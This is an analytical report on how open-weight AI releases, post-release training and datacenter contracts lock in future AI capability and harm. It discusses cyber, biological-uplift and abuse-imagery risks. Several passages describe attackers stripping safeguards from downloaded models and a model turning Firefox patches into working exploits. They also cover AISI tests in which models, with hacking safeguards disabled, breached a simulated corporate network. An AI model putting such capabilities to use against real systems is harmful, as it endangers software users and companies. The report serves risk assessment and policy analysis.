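Smaller models need far less hardware. Mozilla finds that the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up to a given level of frontier performance within a year. Hardware costs therefore put the models a hobbyist can run only months behind those a rich company can run. At Mozilla's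 doubling time for closed models, the frontier's time horizon grows about 4.5-fold in a year.

People can also pay by the token to run open models on someone else's chips. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the hosting company can see and refuse requests, so users give up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive for both legitimate and malicious purposes.

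Skill is another constraint. Developers in Mozilla's survey put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The difficulties they named included computing costs (27%), maintenance (24%) and complex deployment (23%), while only 17% complained that the models were not good enough. These are obstacles to running a dependable commercial product, but someone who needs a model to work once can put up with much more trouble.

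Competition from newer models may be the most important limit on a released model's total use. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights at the end of July 2026 and published those of K3.1 Pro about three months later. If most users switch to each new version, total use of the old one will stay small. Harmful use might decline more slowly, because people who wanted a dangerous ability would have a reason to keep an old model if newer ones lacked it.

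### How a fixed file becomes more capable

Released weights don't change, but anyone who has them can train them further or give them better tools. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced about two months after GLM-5.2 came out, is a recent example of gains from further training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all its gains came from later training.

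Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise builds on K3, with much more training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. An estimate based on K3's original score would have missed most of the hacking ability that its weights made possible with further training.

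Few organizations could have improved K3 as Moonshot did. Moonshot had the original training methods, experienced staff and a great deal of compute, and the public got the improved model only because the company published it. K3's original score is therefore a low estimate of the capability that its release made permanently available, and the improved model's score is a high estimate. The true level depends on who has the compute and the motive to improve the model.

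Better tools cost much less. One such tool is a harness, the software around a model that lets it run programs, see the results and try again. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap. Once someone has written a harness, others can use it with any model they have already downloaded. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

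Release-day scores are a poor basis for commitment accounting because a published model's commitment may need revising whenever someone finds a better way to use it. By contrast, Davis and Socolow revised a power plant's commitment upward only when the plant ran past its expected retirement. A ban on training would not prevent improvements to published models that come from tools alone.

### What developers decide before release

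Users can remove the safeguards in an open-weight model, and no known technique reliably prevents this. A developer who wants to limit what people can do with a model therefore has to act before releasing it. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who wants the missing ability has to supply the data, compute and skill to add it through further training.

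Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack-related material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. A similar version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the hacking test's tasks, compared with 81% for the published model. The published model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

The data cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the 57 points that the further training would have added to K3's score. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, so it may be fairer to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the gain. If the gain took about three months, the cuts removed less than a month of progress at that unusually fast pace.

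The filter's effect on the public level depends on how K3.1 Pro compares with other models that people can download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Publishing the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have raised the best public score to 90.5%, whereas publishing the filtered version left it at 85.7%. The filter lowered K3.1 Pro's own score by 9.5 points, but the best public score is only 4.8 points lower than it would have been without the filter. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the frontier of hacking ability further with an open release. One company's restraint therefore has limited effect if a competitor publishes a stronger model.

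It is unclear how well such filtering works in general. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One method used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt, with gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field. Hacking is a harder case because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to repair.

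Developers can also test a model more strictly before publishing it. The risk management framework recommends acting at lower levels of dangerous capability than for a hosted model, since the developer cannot intervene later. Casper and colleagues want tests to include versions that the testers have modified, which would better show what other people could turn the model into.

A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. Until then, it could still have withdrawn or retrained the model. Another month of hosting would have given the company more time to discover problems and raised the model's lag at release from 64 days to about 94, but users who needed to run the model on their own machines would have had to wait a month longer.

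## Which signed contracts bind

A company that has contracted for future computing capacity can usually pay to get out of the contract, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Such a contract commits the buyer to pay and usually commits a supplier to deliver a building, chips or electricity, but it does not commit anyone to train or release a model. Signed contracts are therefore useful evidence of how much capacity will exist, but poor evidence of how people will use it.

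### Who owes what

Many AI datacenters belong to developers who build them for a single tenant. The tenant commits to years of rent. Oracle's new leases run 15 to 19 years, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (中财网, 2026). Rent starts only when the landlord hands over a finished building with working power and cooling (Sean, 2026, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*), so a landlord who never finishes collects very little. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), prepaid $835 million in the first half of the year on leases that had not begun, about 1% of what it had promised to pay on them. If the handover is long delayed, the tenant often has the right to end the lease. After the handover, most tenants owe rent for the full term whether or not they use the space, though they can look for someone to take it over.

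Buyers of chips and memory sign supply agreements that reserve factory capacity years ahead. Alphabet's agreements run through 2032 and make up most of the $802 billion it had committed under long-term contracts by the end of September 2026. The buyer pays when the supplier delivers. Some orders are much less binding. Amazon can generally cancel its ordinary open orders, so it leaves them out of its published total, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

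AI developers mostly rent chips that a cloud company installs and runs. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Epoch AI reports. The terms of such contracts vary widely. Some of Oracle's largest AI customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, according to Oracle (2026), which gives them a strong reason to stay. Meta has promised one cloud provider up to $14.7 billion over five years, but it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to somebody else. Nvidia made a similar promise in 2025 to its customer CoreWeave, a cloud company, when it agreed to buy whatever datacenter capacity CoreWeave fails to sell through early 2032. Chicago Booth values that deal at $6.3 billion.

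Alphabet's power contracts run for up to 26 years, long enough for five generations of chips. Most have "take-or-pay" terms, under which Alphabet pays for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less. It would owe a substantial fee for ending a contract early. Meta has clean-energy contracts of 9 to 25 years that set no fixed volume, so it can't calculate its total commitment under them.

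Lenders finance much of the construction, and borrowers owe them interest and principal whether or not the datacenter makes money. Specialist cloud companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. Lenders care less about the chips than about who has promised to rent them. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* compares CoreWeave loans backed by the same kind of hardware. CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate when it borrowed against the safest customer contracts, and 5.5 points above it for a loan that relied on three-year contracts.

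### What the payer does with the chips

The company that builds a datacenter doesn't always control how it is used. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but Anthropic now decides which models the chips there train or serve.

Some contracts specify in advance who takes over a datacenter if its tenant defaults. According to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026), Alphabet guarantees $48 billion of other companies' datacenter rent, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and has promised another $27.7 billion. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space. The tenant's plans for its models would end, but the building would probably still be used for AI.

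A company that stopped training larger models could meet all these obligations by using its chips to answer customers' questions, rank advertisements or run other people's models. It could also leave the chips idle and keep paying, but that would be unattractive. Once it owes the rent and a minimum electricity bill, running the chips costs little more, so almost any income from them is worth having. It also needs that income to pay its creditors, which gives it a reason to release products sooner. This pressure could well affect safety decisions, but managers can resist it, whereas they can't refuse to pay rent.

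An estimate of committed computing capacity depends less on which customer signed the contract than on whether somebody will install and run the chips. If an AI developer goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to rent out its share of the chips again, possibly at a price new users can afford. A forecast of total compute in 2028 could still be right, even though the bankruptcy would make a forecast of who will have the most compute wrong.

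### How to read the filings

Under American accounting rules, a company keeps a lease off its balance sheet until the lease begins, and meanwhile reports it in a footnote as the plain sum of all future payments. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 20 years appears as $20 billion, although at 6% interest it is worth about $11.5 billion when the lease starts. Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet together report about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun.

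Purchase commitments appear in another footnote, and companies count them differently. The table shows the figures that Alphabet and Meta reported for September 30, 2026.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $130.5 billion | $355.7 billion |
| When those leases start | 2026 to 2031 | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Length of those leases | 1 to 26 years | Up to 30 years |
| Purchase commitments | $802.1 billion, plus $122.3 billion that is mostly open orders | $454.5 billion |
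| Treatment of contracts with variable amounts | Counts the maximum | Counts the minimum |

Alphabet appears to have committed to nearly twice as much in purchases as Meta, but part of the difference comes from the last row. Alphabet's total is closer to an upper limit, and Meta's is closer to a lower one. Both totals include items other than AI, such as content licenses for Alphabet and consumer hardware for Meta. Meta owes $167 billion (37%) of its purchase commitments by the end of 2027 and the rest later. Some of its leased buildings won't open until the 2030s, and nobody has yet designed the chips that will go into them. Converting these dollar totals into H100e would therefore require guessing future prices and efficiency.

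Cloud companies also report "remaining performance obligations", the money customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. Oracle had $664 billion of these at the end of August 2026, more than eight years of revenue at its current rate. It also had $288 billion of leases that had not begun, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

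Adding those two figures would double-count many data centers, because many of the leased buildings will house chips that Oracle's customers have already agreed to rent. One building can appear four times in three companies' accounts. The AI developer reports a purchase commitment, Oracle reports contracted revenue and a lease, and the landlord reports a loan. Comparing the two figures is more useful because Oracle warns that its leases may not match its customers' contracts, so it could owe rent for years after a customer leaves.

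Estimates of how much companies signed in 2026 are less certain. For the year to mid-October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives $1.3 trillion of leases in its subtitle and slightly under $1 trillion of "binding / non-cancellable" leases in its text. The difference may be leases that tenants can still cancel, since the report describes only the lower figure as non-cancellable. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind both figures.

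Company filings provide a rough check. The $1.3 trillion that the five companies report measures something different from the figure in the subtitle, because it includes leases from earlier years and leaves out other tenants. But its growth is informative. By March 2026, the rating agency Moody's had counted $660 billion of large cloud companies' lease commitments that were not on their balance sheets. If Moody's counted the same companies, the total has since risen by about $640 billion. That increase excludes leases that began during the year and leases signed by other tenants. So slightly under $1 trillion is easy to believe, while $1.3 trillion would require those excluded leases to add about as much as the increase itself.

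### Who loses if demand fails

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the Brookings paper behind the estimate of 183 GW of new American datacenters, examines who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short. The five largest cloud companies will spend more than $800 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly rely on outside investors, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the resulting deals "transform rather than eliminate risk".

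His main example is Hyperion, Meta's planned datacenter of about 2 GW. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. Meta, the only tenant, has signed five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, but can give up part or all of the site when each one ends. Four years is roughly how long computing equipment lasts before it needs replacing, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Meta also bears the cost of construction delays and overruns.

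If Meta gives up the Hyperion site, the owners put it up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. If the guaranteed minimum were $20 billion and the site sold for only $12 billion in a weak market, Meta would owe $8 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta is certain to owe either more rent or a payment under the guarantee (which could be zero if the site sold well), yet its balance sheet shows neither. In a downturn, Meta's shareholders would therefore bear most of the loss at Hyperion, and the lenders would lose money only if Meta could not pay.

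Other projects depend on weaker tenants. In a project financed 90% by debt, a 10% fall in cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake, and any further fall would hurt the lenders. About $1.4 trillion of debt already finances off-balance-sheet deals, and banks hold roughly half, according to 许's Chinese summary of an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave pay 14% to 17% interest, compared with 6.58% on the Hyperion bond when it was issued.

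These contracts could also fail together. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes a loop in which long-term commitments raise companies' valuations, higher valuations let them borrow more, and the loans pay for more construction. If investors began to doubt the commitments, the same loop would reduce borrowing. If each of 100 contracts has a 70% chance of being fulfilled, the expected number fulfilled is 70, but nearly all of them may be fulfilled in a good market and far fewer in a crash.

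### The cost of stopping a one-gigawatt site

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures allow an estimate of an unlocking cost. One gigawatt of AI datacenter costs about $41 billion: $11 billion for the building, $2 billion for power infrastructure and $28 billion for computing equipment. A datacenter of that size would hold about 5,850 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 1.05 million H100e, or enough for 5.3 million H100e-years over five years of continuous running.

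The table assumes that the equipment loses its value evenly over 5 years and the building and power infrastructure over 20. It leaves out resale, termination fees and any replacement chips.

| When the project stops | Value lost | Compute avoided (million H100e-years) | Cost per H100e-year avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building finished, no equipment bought | $13 billion | 5.3 | $2,500 |
| Opening day | $41 billion | 5.3 | $7,800 |
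| After 3 years | $22 billion | 2.1 | $10,600 |
| After 5 years | $10 billion | 0 | Not applicable |

Cancelling before the equipment is bought costs about a third as much as cancelling on opening day and avoids the same amount of computing. Cancelling before construction starts would cost even less, perhaps only deposits and fees. Once the site opens, the total loss shrinks by about $6 billion a year, but the cost per H100e-year avoided rises because the unused building makes up a larger share of the loss. If the owner found another good use for the building, only the equipment would count toward the loss, and the cost would stay at about $5,300 per H100e-year throughout the chips' lives.

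Erickson and his co-authors would leave out money already spent and count the cost of closing a working site as the income it would still have earned, minus its running costs. The lost value shown in the table is a reasonable substitute for that figure if the owner's original expectations were about right. It is probably too low at 2026's high rental prices, and would be too high in a glut.

Even after a project stops, its chips may run somewhere else. A company with a binding supply agreement may have to take the chips even if it abandons the building. It would then install them at another site, so cancelling the project would neither save the $28 billion nor prevent much computing. After a datacenter opens, its owner can reduce its own loss by selling working chips to another operator, but the chips keep running. The unlocking cost for a single company can therefore be far lower than the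 cost of removing the same capacity from the world's stock.

### Cancellations since 2025

The best-known cancellations of the current boom came in early 2025. That February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two datacenter operators, citing delays to buildings and power. The cancellations did not lead to a lasting retreat, and by August 2026 Microsoft had $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun, the most of any company.

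Since then, delays and changed terms have been easier to find than cancellations. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis reported a delay at an Oracle site in New Mexico that involved force majeure, meaning events outside a party's control that excuse it from a deadline. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to new revenue-sharing terms that month, which did not change the capacity, and neither did xAI's rental of Colossus 1.

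This record suggests that computing capacity under signed contracts is very likely to be delivered eventually, but much less likely to be delivered on time. But the record comes from a period when nearly everybody wanted more capacity. When rents are rising, a tenant who no longer needs a building can pass it on at a profit, and a landlord who loses a tenant can find another. Nobody has yet had to enforce hundreds of billions of dollars of these contracts in a falling market. Microsoft's cancellations also show how a reluctant tenant might get out of a contract, since late delivery is common and can give the tenant a legal reason to leave.

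### Whether governments would owe compensation

A new rule could stop a project that its owners would prefer to finish, and the contracts would determine who bears the loss at first. If the rule prevents a landlord from completing a building, the tenant may never owe rent, and the landlord and its lenders bear the loss. If it bans only a certain use, such as very large training runs, the landlord can still deliver the building, and the tenant will usually have to pay for it. Either party might then ask the government for compensation.

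Disputes over fossil fuels offer some guidance, although the outcomes differ. In 2019 the Netherlands banned burning coal for electricity from 2030. The energy company RWE, which had opened a Dutch coal plant four years earlier, sought about €1.4 billion through international arbitration. A court in The Hague rejected separate claims by RWE and another owner in 2022, ruling that they could have foreseen such a rule and had time to adapt. RWE later dropped the arbitration. Germany negotiated instead and promised two companies up to €4.35 billion for closing plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal.

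Claims for projects that never opened have also had mixed results. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay the oil company Rockhopper €190 million after it refused permission for an offshore field. The award was far more than Rockhopper had spent because it reflected the company's expected profits. A review panel annulled it in 2025 on procedural grounds. The developer of the Keystone XL pipeline sought $15 billion from the United States after the government revoked its permit in 2021. Arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2024 because the trade agreement it relied on no longer applied.

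Applying the Rockhopper approach to AI datacenters would be expensive for governments. If a government stopped a one-gigawatt site before its equipment arrived, compensation for money spent would be up to $13 billion. Compensation for expected profits could be several times that if investors were optimistic, and a government that stopped many sites would face many such claims.

But American companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, can't use investment treaties to sue their own government. They would have to argue that a rule amounted to taking their property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Courts usually weigh how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of rule caused the loss. Like the Dutch ruling, this test favors governments that give early warning. It also makes a temporary halt easier to defend than a permanent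 one. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

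## From capability to harm

Climate researchers can convert tonnes of CO2 into warming with one number, regardless of who emits the gas or where, but no single number converts AI capability into harm. A criminal gang can do great damage with a model that is good at hacking, while software makers can prevent damage if they use the model first to find flaws in their own products. An estimate of harm therefore needs several quantities, most of which change from month to month.

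### What takes the place of a fixed rate

For harm that people cause on purpose, a simple version is:

expected harm per year = attackers with access × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers depends on how many people want to cause the harm and how many of them can get a suitable model. Their chance of success depends on the model's capability, how many targets are exposed and how well those targets are defended. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists similar factors (deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience) and recommends judging all four together. By its reasoning, whether a given model is safe enough to release can change from year to year as defences strengthen or weaken.

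An attacker's success rate does not rise in proportion to its capability. Attacking one of AISI's older simulated networks takes 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't retry completes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step, the success rate is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Real models do retry, which softens the effect, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a nearly useless attacker into a dangerous one, whereas a ton of CO2 has no such threshold.

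The harm a model can cause depends as much on who uses it as on the model itself. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers' safety tests often describe the imagined attacker only vaguely, and proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Even if a test shows no danger from an amateur working for a weekend, a funded team might still cause harm with a year's work. Amateurs can also benefit from professionals' work, since a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for them to download.

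Errors in these inputs multiply. If each of the formula's four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be off by a factor of nine. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Calculating it requires a baseline, which describes what attackers would have used otherwise. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a harmful task in a year, and 5% of them succeed with a newly published model. The model's marginal risk depends on how many of them would have succeeded without it.

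| What attackers would otherwise have used | Success rate without the new model | Extra successes due to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 1% | 40 |
| Open-weight models already published | 4% | 10 |
| A closed model, through a stolen or resold account | 5% | 0 |

Each of the three answers is correct for its own baseline. For example, Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, and that other leading open models did about as well. Compared with any of those models, gpt-oss-120b added very little. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, so the release would look far more serious compared with a world without language models.

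Baselines also go out of date. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June 2026 that open models were so close to the frontier that restricting Anthropic's Mythos Preview no longer mattered much. That was premature, because in AISI's tests the next month the best open model was level with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the large jump that came with Mythos Preview in April. By late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open model had reached the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Uren's argument had become much stronger in four months, although Mythos Preview itself had not changed.

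Judging releases one at a time also hides their combined risk. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every release looks minor, yet the total rises by 63%. If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release added nothing. An inventory of committed harm should therefore compare the risk with all published models to the risk if none of them existed. It can then divide the difference among the models in order of release, so that the shares add up to the total.

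### Sexual-abuse imagery

Some harmful uses of released models are already happening and don't need to be forecast. Offenders make sexual images of children with image models they have downloaded. They run the models on their own computers, where no company can see or refuse their requests. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined one dark-web forum in 2023 and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a single month. It assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 the year before.

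These counts prove that the harm is real, but they measure it poorly. The IWF counts what its analysts find, so a change in where they look can change the total. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while checking material it had collected to train its own models. Most of the increase therefore did not come from offenders using AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that cases of AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

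Of the harms considered here, this one is most like the emissions of a running power plant. The models are already public, small enough for home computers and good enough for the purpose, so a halt to new chips, training or releases would not end the abuse. If this use of today's models fell by 10% a year, the eventual total, by the formula for published weights, would be ten times the first year's. Better models can still make the harm worse, as the jump in videos suggests, and police can reduce it.

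### Biological misuse

Waiting to count biological attacks would be reckless, because a single success could kill a great many people. Researchers instead give volunteers harmless or simulated tasks and compare those who have AI with those who don't. The results differ greatly between tasks done on paper and tasks done in a laboratory.

Anthropic ran a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and the margin of error on each average was 13 points.

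A larger study by Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet.

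*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory study by the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on practical tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

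The laboratory result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people finished that a trial of this size could reliably have detected only an improvement of about threefold or more. The three studies, none of which used the models of late 2026, have consistent findings if AI helps a lot with knowledge and planning but practical skill remains the harder obstacle.

This evidence is hard to use for commitments because it arrives late. Active Site's volunteers did their work between June and August 2025, and the results appeared about half a year later, in February 2026. Open models take about that long to match closed ones, so by the time a careful trial shows how much a closed model can help a novice, an equally capable model may already be available to download.

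Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Even a perfect trial would supply only one factor in the formula. No laboratory study can determine another, the number of people who would seriously attempt such an attack. Suppose ten people a year would try, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and AI doubled that chance. The yearly probability of a successful attack would rise from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If 100 people would try, it would rise from about 1% to 2%.

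### Hackers and defenders use the same models

An AI model that can find a flaw in a program is useful both to a thief and to the program's developers. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. He still saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

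A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do this. Firefox's developers had published security fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 worked backward from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A surge in fixes can therefore raise the danger for a few days or weeks before lowering it.

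Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to use AI. An attacker loses nothing when most of an agent's attempts fail, but a company whose own agent breaks its payment system suffers the same kind of harm an attack could cause. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that this imbalance would probably increase AI-enabled attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. At that time, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

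Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The NCSC's statement is strong evidence that criminals use published models, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, because it doesn't give the number of additional victims. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into ten with AI, the monthly number of AI-assisted attacks rises by ten but the harm doesn't change.

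Lower costs probably do mean more victims in time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thinks the strain on the people responding to such emergencies looks like the system working. Both can be true, since attackers can no longer secretly use a flaw once it has been made public and fixed. Whether the published models have done more harm than good in cybersecurity so far is an open question. For sexual-abuse imagery, no such benefit offsets the harm.

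### What the December 2026 test measured

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two closed OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to discover its own way in.

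GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). With 12 successes in 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%.

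Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main differences between AISI's test and an attack on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had no chance to show what they could do beyond this test.

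Other tests show large gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though smaller than those on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, measured attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

The price matters because it determines which targets are worth attacking. Ignoring labor and the risk of arrest, an attack pays if:

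chance of success > cost of an attempt / payoff

An attacker who expects a $100,000 payoff breaks even at a success rate of 0.17% if an attempt costs $168, or 0.43% if it costs $429. A real network could therefore be hundreds of times harder to beat than Zero Energy and still be worth attacking. Good monitoring helps, but it would have to stop nearly every attempt to deter such an attacker by lowering the success rate alone.

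### When the public might get the same ability

The open-weight lag gives a rough date for when anyone could download a model this capable. AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, and Barry's later estimate is six to seven months. OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, around the time it launched the model. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached the level needed to beat Zero Energy, and AISI had published tests of it by September 28. The table counts the lag from both dates.

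| Starting point | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, late September 2026 | Late January 2027 | Late March 2027 | Late April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |

The upper row is the better guide to when an open model could beat this network regardless of cost, and the lower row is the better guide to when one could do it as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra. The price might fall to that level sooner than the lower row suggests, since open models have often cost less to run than the closed models they match.

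These dates are forecasts, so they don't belong in an inventory of commitments. No published model is known to have beaten Zero Energy, so the dates can only come true if a developer trains a more capable model and chooses to publish it. Developers can also slow this down, as Moonshot did by filtering its training data. According to the risk management framework, Z.ai did so by letting selected security firms examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. The lag is also estimated from earlier models, and AISI warned in July that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

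A cut-off assumption keeps the forecast and the commitment apart. Under "no new releases", committed harm is what people will do with the models they can already download, including GLM-5.3 and its ability to turn Firefox fixes into attacks. Expected harm also counts future releases, weighted by their probability. Suppose published models lead to 1,000 additional break-ins a year, and one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would raise that to 3,000. If there is a 70% chance that somebody publishes such a model by the middle of 2027, then:

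expected harm = 1,000 + 0.7 × (3,000 − 1,000) = 2,400 break-ins a year

All three inputs are guesses, but separating the two terms matters for policy. A rule that prevented the release could avoid the 1,400 break-ins in the second term, but only better defences or the arrest of attackers could reduce the 1,000 in the first. Calling all 2,400 "locked in" overstates what past decisions have settled and suggests that it is too late for the rule to help.

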